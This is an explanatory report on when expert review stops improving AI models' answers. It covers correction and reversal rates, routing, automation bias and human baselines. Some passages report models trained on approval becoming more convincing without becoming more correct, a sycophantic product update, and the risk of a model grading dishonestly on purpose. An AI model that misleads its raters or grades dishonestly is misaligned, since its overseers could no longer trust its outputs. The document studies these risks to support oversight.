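# Forecasting when expert reviewers stop improving on AI models, field by field

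## What expert evaluators do and three ways a model can overtake them

An expert evaluator is a qualified person who judges whether an AI model's answer is right or good. Doctors grade answers to medical questions, lawyers mark up draft contracts, and programmers read code before it goes into a product. AI companies use these judgements to train and test models, and hospitals, firms and public offices use them to decide whether to act on a model's output. These uses depend on experts being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, but models have already surpassed specialists on some kinds of question. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. At some point, an expert's review no longer improves a model's answer, or makes it worse. That point may come at different times in different fields, and forecasting it requires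 first specifying what the model is overtaking.

The work has grown into an industry. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data and tests to AI developers, counted more than five million experts in the company's network. Far fewer work on any one day, when Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Rates vary widely, and Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) described bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors who in some cases earn hundreds of dollars an hour. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a similar platform with about 3,000 experts, run by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

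### Where expert judgement enters

Developers first need expert evaluation during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. A model that has already learned from a large amount of text is trained on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them using a mix of reward signals, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

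Many of those signals originally come from people. In a preference rating, an expert reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Asking an expert about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the expert's choice, then use it to score answers. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

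A rubric is the more explicit alternative. The expert writes down what a good answer must contain and how much each item matters, and a grader (a person or, more often, a model) checks the items one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is the k-th criterion, wₖ its weight and s the score on that criterion. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for ordering the right scan and 2 for plain language. An answer that forgets the scan earns 7 out of 10, and training pushes the model towards answers that remember it.

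A machine can copy a small amount of expert judgement and apply it widely. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), an AI judge with expert guidance agreed closely with experts on which sources in a model's answer were bad (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The same kind of judge without the guidance scored 0.03. A machine presumably spreads the experts' mistakes as widely as their knowledge.

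The second place developers use experts is in testing. Experts write the questions and the answer key, which is the set of reference answers used to score a model, or they grade the model's answers by hand. The people who wrote the tasks for *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, had 14 years of experience on average. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of European executives' decisions, took more than 4,000 hours of expert grading for 413 questions. Companies also ask experts simply to try a new model before release and say whether anything seems wrong.

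Third, experts review a model's answers when it is in use. A radiologist signs the report, an engineer approves the code change, or an official confirms the decision. Here the expert's verdict decides what happens to a patient or client, rather than teaching or measuring the model. In the EU, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions.

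### When the judge is less accurate than the model

A reward model learns what its experts approve of, which is not always what is right. Training on their approval makes a model more accurate as long as the experts can tell right answers from answers that only look right. When they cannot, both kinds of answer earn the same reward, so training does not favor the right ones.

Approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model to produce more answers like it, while rejecting a correct answer only wastes that answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore treats false approvals as the errors that matter most for training. Among the AI judges it examined, false approvals made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of 20 set-ups.

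How much of this happens in practice is less settled than the theory. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a small model trained against an AI judge with no answer key won more approval without becoming more accurate. The judge approved far fewer wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first. The best-known experiment with human judges is less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people without making the model more correct. But the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* traced much of the effect to faults in the set-up, such as cutting the reading passages so short that the model usually could not have known the answer. The article re-ran only one setting with those faults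 fixed, and there training raised accuracy. It did not repeat the part with human judges, and it accepts that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead.

At least one case comes from a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, and the model became noticeably more flattering. Some of the company's expert testers had said beforehand that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they could not say exactly what was wrong. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test users liked it, and withdrew it within days. In this case, the users were weaker judges than the experts.

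Grading errors make it harder for tests to distinguish strong models. If a grader marks each answer correctly 75% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets a measured score of 70%, and one with 95% gets 72.5%. This halves the real difference, and on a test of a few hundred questions chance would easily obscure the remaining 2.5 points. Faulty answer keys also distort scores at the top of the scale. If 8% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 92%, while a model that repeats the experts' mistakes can score higher.

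In some fields, it is unclear what the correct answers are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) measured how far experts agreed when rating the same responses. The agreement statistic for one factor, how well a response kept boundaries, was 0.087, where 1 would be full agreement. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. A benchmark built on such ratings measures how closely a model matches a particular group of raters, so saying that a model has "overtaken" the experts means very little until someone finds an outside standard.

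### The three crossovers

Where there is such a standard, a single medical case can show what happens. A patient comes in breathless and with a sore calf two days after a long flight, and a later scan shows a clot in the lung. A doctor can encounter this case in any of three roles.

A doctor can answer a diagnostic question by reading the patient's notes and naming the diagnosis. Researchers can give a hundred such cases to doctors and to a model, then score both against what the scans later showed. The *answering crossover* is the date from which the model answers questions in the field more accurately than experts do.

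She can grade an answer that a colleague or a model has written, such as "pneumonia", by marking it right or wrong. The model marks the same answers. The *judging crossover* is the date from which the model's marks are more accurate than the experts'.

She can also edit the model's diagnosis before it goes into the record. The comparison is then between the model's answers before and after her review. The *review crossover* is the date from which an expert's review of a model's answers no longer raises their accuracy.

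Suppose the model is right in 90 of the hundred cases and the doctor, working alone, is right in 80, so the answering crossover has passed. If she corrects four of the model's ten errors but changes two of its correct answers to wrong ones, 92 answers end up right, and her review is still worth having. If she corrects the same four but makes five correct answers wrong, only 89 end up right, and the hospital would have done better to leave the model's answers alone. Nobody can tell from her score of 80 which of these will happen.

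Each crossover date matters for a different part of the expert's work. The answering crossover matters most to experts who write ideal responses and answer keys, the judging crossover to those who compare and grade responses, and the review crossover to those who sign off on them. A company might reasonably stop asking doctors to write ideal responses while still paying them to check what its model tells patients.

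In some fields, models are not yet close to overtaking experts in any of these three ways. On *EuroExec*, in August 2026, the best models met the bar for a solved question only about half the time, while human experts met it more than nine times in ten. *EuroExec* also concludes that automatic graders still cannot match human ones, but this result is harder to use because the human grades were the standard, so an AI grader could at best have equalled them. A study can show AI graders overtaking human ones only if it scores both against an answer key that depends on neither.

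### Why the dates can differ

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once that it explains every symptom when someone names it. In fields where checking is easier, experts should remain useful judges for some time after models surpass them at answering.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. A long answer with forty references can take longer to check than to write, and a wrong diagnosis can fit the symptoms nearly as well as the right one. There is also some evidence that the abilities to answer and to judge go together, at least in models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how well a model judged answers it could repair by itself and answers it could repair only with a user's feedback. Its accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on the second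 set. If the same is true of experts, they will judge worst on the questions they could not have answered, which is where a stronger model most needs checking. The gap between the first two crossovers might then be short.

The other reason is that a judge who is less accurate on average can still catch errors that a more accurate one misses, if the two make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and paid online raters checked facts in a model's answers. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Handing only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The raters were not specialists, and the gain came from choosing which items they saw rather than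 having them review everything.

The review crossover can also come early, because people who see a machine's answer first tend to accept it, which is called automation bias. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed was in front of them. A doctor who approves whatever the model writes adds nothing, even if she would still do better than the model on her own.

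Each of these dates depends on the reviewers as well as the model, because reviewers' skills also change. The raters in the fact-checking study improved from 75.1% to 82.7% with practice. In hospitals and law firms, the worry is that skills will decline. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI drafts and writing none may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

### Scalable oversight

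Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise models that know more than they do, usually with help from AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. The methods share the idea of changing what the person has to judge. A doctor might hear two models argue about a diagnosis, or check one small step of the reasoning at a time, instead of judging the whole diagnosis unaided. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the supervision by specialty, because no single expert may be able to verify all of a superhuman answer. Some researchers, including Jain and colleagues, prefer the term "amplified oversight", since "scalable" can also mean oversight of a very large number of outputs, which is a separate difficulty. Most of this is still research, and *Comprehension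 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) expects expert supervision to cost more as models' outputs grow more complex. The crossovers mark when unaided experts stop being enough in each field.

### What review is for besides accuracy

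The three crossovers measure only accuracy, but there are other reasons to keep a person in the process. Someone has to answer for a decision when it goes wrong, and people may refuse to accept a machine's ruling on their benefits or their liberty, however good its record. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that even if an AI agent predicts the consequences of a choice more accurately than the engineers do, the right to make that choice can still belong to the project's owners, who answer for its costs and risks.

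Jain and colleagues argue that people are, by definition, more accurate than any model on questions of values, meaning what people want. They also question whether models can be trusted as graders, because a capable model might one day grade dishonestly on purpose, and its average accuracy under ordinary conditions would give little warning.

So a hospital past the review crossover could have good reasons to keep requiring a doctor's signature, but it could not rely on the signature to make diagnoses more accurate. This also affects accountability. Under the EU's data protection rules, a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the data. An employer can grant the authority, but whether the reviewer still knows enough has to be measured.

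## Measuring what a reviewer adds to a model's answer

The doctor who turned 90 right diagnoses into 92, or into 89, corrected some of the model's wrong answers and changed some of its right ones to wrong. Whether her review helps depends on how often she does each, and on how many right and wrong answers the model gives her.

### The break-even rule

Call the model's accuracy a. The correction rate, c, is the share of the model's wrong answers that end up right after review. The reversal rate, h, is the share of its right answers that end up wrong. Before review, a share (1 − a) of all answers is wrong, and the reviewer rescues c of those. A share a is right, and she loses h of those. So

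accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − ah

Review helps when the gain is larger than the loss, which means (1 − a)c > ah. Collecting the terms in a gives c > a(c + h), and therefore

review helps only while a < c / (c + h)

A reviewer who corrects 30% of the model's errors and reverses 5% of its right answers breaks even when the model's accuracy is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.857. The table shows what happens as the model improves and her two rates stay the same.

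| Model's accuracy | Gained by corrections | Lost by reversals | Net effect of review | Model's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.0 points | 3.5 points | +5.5 points | 0.85 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 | 1.39 |
| 85.7% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 4.75 | −3.25 | 2.94 |

The last column uses a scale that makes the rule simpler. Dividing both sides of (1 − a)c > ah by (1 − a)h gives c/h > a/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the odds that the model is right, for example 4 to 1 at 80%. Taking natural logarithms, review helps only while

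ln(a / (1 − a)) < ln(c / h)

The left-hand side is the model's log-odds, which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 4.60 at 99%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. This difference is sensible because the first step removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. The right-hand side (here ln 6, or 1.79) depends only on the reviewer, so we can use a forecast of the model's log-odds to estimate the date when the reviewer will stop improving on its answers.

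Small changes in h can move the break-even point substantially. The doctor in the earlier example corrected four of the ten errors, so her c was 0.40. When she reversed two of the 90 right answers, her break-even point was about 0.95. When she reversed five, it was about 0.88, already below the model's accuracy of 0.90. At 95% accuracy, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a reviewer who reverses more than 1/19 of those right answers, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error.

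If a reviewer approves every answer, c and h are both zero and accuracy never changes. If she instead ignores the model and always substitutes her own answer, accuracy after review equals her own accuracy. Her review then stops helping on the day the model becomes more accurate than she is, so the review crossover and the answering crossover are the same date. A reviewer can stay useful after that date only by overruling the model much more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

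Some optimistic calculations leave out reversals. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the error rates of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time, and gets a joint failure rate of 6%. This sets c at 0.80 and h at zero, so review never stops helping. It also assumes that the person is no more likely to err on the questions the AI gets wrong. A reversal rate of just 10% would lower the joint accuracy from 94% to 87%.

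Review also costs money, so it stops being worth paying for while it still improves accuracy. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) compares the expected loss from accepting an answer immediately with the cost of a review plus the expected loss from the errors that remain after it. In terms of c and h, with k as the cost of a review and L as the loss from one error, this comparison favors review when a < (c − k/L) / (c + h). If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, the reviewer in the table is worth paying only while the model's accuracy is below 80%.

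### Getting the two rates from data

To count corrections and reversals, researchers need to score each answer before and after review against the same answer key. Total scores don't show how many of each occurred. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4, asked to check its own work on 200 school mathematics problems, went from 191 right answers to 183. The model could have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled seventeen. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had earlier split models' self-correction in a similar way, into keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones.

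The rates at which a reviewer corrects errors and spoils right answers depend on the whole set-up, including the task and what the reviewer sees. Reitich had two small models each re-solve 500 arithmetic problems after reading the other's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 errors but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. After reading Llama's, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 errors and replaced 10 of its 173 right answers with wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. A hospital should presumably be wary of applying a doctor's correction rate on short diagnostic puzzles to discharge letters.

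As the model improves, c may fall, because the easy errors probably disappear first. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models, at 94%, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the two weaker ones corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Three models checking themselves are weak evidence about experts checking a model. But if c for the reviewer in the table fell similarly, from 0.30 to 0.17, her break-even point would drop from 86% to 77%, and the model would reach it sooner.

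It is also harder to estimate c precisely when the model is good, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct. A thousand answers from a model that is 95% accurate contain about fifty errors. If a reviewer corrects 30% of them, the 95% margin of error on that figure is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

Experiments often collect people's answers and the model's answers separately, with no review step. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines three quantities for this case. The *opportunity* is the share of all items on which the person is right and the model is wrong. The *risk* is the share on which the model is right and the person is wrong. The *oracle* is an imaginary chooser that always picks a right answer if either has given one, so its accuracy is the model's accuracy plus the opportunity.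 Choosing between the two sets of answers can improve on the more accurate set by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

Complementarity means that a person and a model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. The oracle sets the upper limit on it. A real system has to approach that limit by routing, in which a rule chooses the person's answer or the model's for each item without knowing which is right.

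Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of this so far on tasks related to AI safety. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters judged, for instance, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was lying, or whether a statement about a culture was true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. At least three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

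Without help, people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and wrong where it was right on 15.5% (the risk). An oracle that chose the right answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. People also added more than a second model could. Their errors had a correlation of 0.41 with each model's, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

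Routing achieved almost none of this potential gain in accuracy. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. The routers had too little information about which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, while chance would give 50%. A separate router, which read only the question and applied rules about what people are good at, did no better because its rules came from an earlier set of tasks and did not work on these.

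The team also tried helping the raters before they answered. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table shows the results when the raters' answer is treated as final, so that c and h apply. The reversal rates, the break-even points and Gemini's accuracy are calculated from the shares that Shi and colleagues report.

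| | Correction rate | Reversal rate | Break-even point | Model alone | People's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, against Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 61% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Shown Sonnet's candidates | 20.6% | 16.4% | 56% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, against Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 62% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Given Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | 10.9% | 67% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

Both kinds of help made people more likely to side with the model, so they corrected far fewer of its errors but also spoiled fewer of its right answers. Showing candidate answers did more harm than good. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate on the screen was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection test and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence. On these figures, the subtasks did slightly more good than harm, since reversals halved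 and the final answers were about a point more accurate than Gemini's alone. A falling correction rate therefore does not by itself prove that help is harmful.

The result is still worrying for oversight, because a router sends people only the items on which the model is predicted to fail, and the assisted raters had got worse on those items. They also gave more false approvals, the more damaging kind of error in training. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

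There is no record that raters were assigned to conditions at random, so the comparison between conditions is not a clean experiment. The researchers also found that unequal panel sizes had skewed the comparison on one dataset, where the unaided group had about seven ratings per question and the assisted groups about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, so help looked harmful only because the assisted panels were smaller. The researchers removed the extra ratings before the final analysis.

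The greater limit is that most of the raters were not experts in the fields they judged, so we can't infer from the 62.5% figure how a cardiologist or a tax lawyer would compare with the same models. An expert should have a higher c and a lower h on her own subject, and her break-even point could be far above 61%. She may also have learned from the same textbooks as the model, in which case her errors might overlap with the model's more than a layperson's do. Shi and colleagues also kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and dropped several because models already had near-maximum scores, so the 12.7% opportunity applies to tasks that are still hard for models. Seeing a model's answer probably influences experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who changed their estimates to match an AI's advice went from wrong to right 29 times and from right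 to wrong 38 times.

### Why combining ratings worked for fact-checking

Rishub Jain led this study and two earlier ones on the same question, and the earlier two got different results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and online raters on knowledge questions, long documents, fact-finding and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, the raters' majority 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%. A study of that size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain, so the result is indistinguishable from no gain. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, routing added 1.6 points to the model's accuracy, and 3.6 points when raters had some well-chosen help.

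This happened even though the fact-checking model was much more accurate and left less room for improvement. The difference comes from the items where each model's confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues sampled their model 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement as its confidence, which tracked its accuracy fairly well. When agreement was low, people's accuracy dropped much less than the model's. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the model on those items, which made up about 15% of the total, and this accounts for the overall gain of 1.6 points.

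Xu and colleagues had neither advantage. Their model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and on the deception tasks its confidence did not help predict whether it was right. On the test items where it was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%. The raters also missed most of the questions the model missed, which is unsurprising because some came from doctoral-level science tests. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

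Fact-checking suits people because anyone with a search engine and patience can often find the evidence. On other tasks, the raters' lack of training may have lowered the result. Xu and colleagues expect that the results could be very different with experts, particularly on the science questions. Their study is therefore better evidence about confidence as a routing signal than about how much a specialist could add.

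The kind of help also mattered. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of an AI assistant on the low-confidence sentences. Showing the assistant's verdict and reasoning together made raters worse on sentences the model had got wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the model was right, and left it about the same where the model was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). In effect, this lowered h without lowering c. But when the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were working alone.

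### What earlier experiments found

Results from a wider set of experiments are consistent with the break-even rule. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, expressing each as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

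The average includes both gains and losses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that human-AI combinations gained (g = 0.46) in experiments where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) where the AI was better. This is roughly what we would expect if typical reviewers are only modestly selective, so that their break-even point is not far above their own accuracy.

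These numbers warrant some caution, partly because most of the AI systems were older and simpler than chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, and that human-AI combinations lost performance in decision tasks but gained it in creating content. Checking a model's answer is a decision task.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same team's earlier exercise for generative AI. AI agents found and coded the studies, with small checks by the researchers, and produced 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of them in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. An experiment without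 that test cannot show whether review adds anything to the model's answer. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work between them, though this is a correlation across very different experiments.

### Why reviewers miss errors and overturn right answers

The most familiar cause of a low correction rate is automation bias, which is partly a way of saving effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Automation bias also lowers h, so even in the extreme case it makes review useless but not harmful.

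Reviewers do harm only when they make the opposite error and overrule a right answer. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than people do, and it shows up as a high reversal rate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) attributes it partly to people losing trust in an algorithm after a mistake they would forgive in a colleague, and reports that it is often stronger among experts in the field. If so, experts may lose part of their advantage over lay raters, because they know enough to catch more errors but are also more likely to overrule a right answer.

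Lie detection is a clear case because people are barely better than chance at it and don't know this. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it. In the paper's own experiment, 373 people saw judgements from a supposed AI lie detector. They followed it more when they knew it was 89% accurate than when they knew it was 54% accurate, but they departed from it more often the more confident it was, especially when it called someone a liar. Their involvement either lowered the model's performance or made no difference. Accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences that most professional judgements do not, so the size of the effect may be peculiar to this task.

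The same group of people can both follow wrong advice and reject right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies in members of the public and in cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but both groups rejected right advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Whatever made the cadets harder to mislead did not make them more willing to accept right advice. Training reviewers to be more sceptical might therefore raise c and leave h unchanged, which would be fine for a mediocre model but not enough for an excellent one.

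Some reversals come from weighing evidence poorly and have little to do with distrust. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a study of hundreds of radiologists who shifted their assessments towards an AI's prediction, but by too little. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though the AI had used much the same information. On average they were no better with the AI than without it, although it outperformed about three-quarters of them.

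Falling vigilance is the cause most closely tied to a model's progress. As errors become rarer, a careful reviewer finds fewer of them and struggles more to keep looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but if alertness fades that fast, a reviewer will almost never be alert when overseeing a model that fails visibly once in a hundred tasks.

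Paying reviewers for accuracy does not easily fix this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a reviewer who chooses how much effort to spend and is paid according to the accuracy of the final answers. When the model is right 80% of the time, catching half of its errors raises accuracy by ten points. When it is right 99% of the time, catching half raises accuracy by only half a point, so the bonus per point would have to be twenty times as large to make the effort equally worthwhile. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the model approaches perfection. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, concludes that a firm might rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps reviewers attentive. Employers could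 instead pay for something other than final accuracy, such as finding planted errors. Otherwise, a correction rate measured while the model made many mistakes will probably overstate the share of errors the same reviewer catches a year later, when the model makes fewer.

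## Setting up a fair comparison between experts and models

How well experts score against a model depends heavily on how researchers test them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 questions about images to people under different conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards answered 66.9% of the questions correctly, and 13 of 20 models beat them. People who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly, and only 6 of those models beat them.

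A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same test a model takes. Kang and colleagues also read 101 reports that introduced image-question tests. Just over half gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review in which Wei and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere in AI evaluation, including small samples of easily recruited people, different questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

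### Who counts as an expert

*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places people and models on one scale of ability. A skilled generalist scores 1.54, a specialist 2.54, a committee of specialists 2.97, and a top performer, such as a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in that data, scores 2.81, which is above the single specialist but below the committee. Whether the answering crossover has happened therefore depends on whether "the expert" means a specialist or a committee.

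The human baseline should usually be whoever would otherwise do the work. If a hospital would ask one cardiologist, the baseline should be an average cardiologist. If a company pays three graders and takes the majority verdict, the baseline should be the majority verdict of three graders. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That suits a study of general ability, but it would put the crossover in medicine far too early.

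The best attempt from a panel is a harder standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan AI experiments. It recruited 24 researchers, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. The best model, Opus 5.5, still needed less than half as much computing to reach the same result. But this baseline rises with the number of people in the panel. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five averages 1.16. A study with bigger panels would therefore find a later crossover for the same models.

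Majority voting also makes experts harder for a model to match. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. With five experts, it is right 94.2% of the time. Real experts share some mistakes, so they gain less. Researchers can avoid much of the argument over which human score to use by publishing every person's answers, so that anyone can calculate the average, majority and best scores.

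Experts can also look good because they helped to pick the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that experts scored 65% on the full GPQA test, and that its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, kept questions that the expert checkers had answered correctly. Those checkers' scores on Diamond therefore don't measure how hard it is for experts. *From Human-Level AI Tales* gives the experts' average on Diamond as about 70%.

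One answer per question is enough to estimate average performance, provided that many different people give the answers. If two doctors answer a thousand questions, the results mostly reflect the abilities of those two doctors. Measuring a majority vote takes at least three people per question, and Kang and colleagues had a median of six in each condition.

### Time, tools, pay and help from AI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* advises giving people and models the same instructions, answer format and tools. Format alone can matter a lot. People's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues replaced a choice between two answers with the original two to five options.

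Testing both sides under the same conditions can still be unfair to one of them. On a test of finding small details in large images, people in that study scored at most 60.6%, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens. The researchers advise future studies to allow zooming or to label the human score as limited by the display.

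Time limits can also make the comparison unfair. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lets models run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Giving specialists an hour with pencil and paper would be a poor comparison. Experts should get the few minutes they would have in a real clinic if the question is whether review helps there, and as long as they find useful if the question is whether people can still check the model at all. Testing experts at two or three time limits would answer both questions.

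Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts and models the same computing and time budgets, but a run by their best model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so equal spending might have widened the model's lead. They also paid the experts to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. Paying per question rewards people for rushing, so hourly pay with a bonus for right answers is probably safer for a baseline, though it costs more.

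Experts should not use AI in a study of the answering crossover, because an expert's answers cannot show whether the model has overtaken her if she consulted it. Jaffe and Sherburn barred people from using AI to design or interpret experiments, though the same AI coder carried out the experiments for people and models alike. In a study of the review crossover, the expert has to see the model's answer. A good study of this kind would also measure the model alone and randomly assign experts to work with or without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for such trials.

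A comparison needs to give a date and the exact version of the model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A comparison that names only "a leading chatbot" could have used a model from any point in that period.

### What a faulty answer key does to the scores

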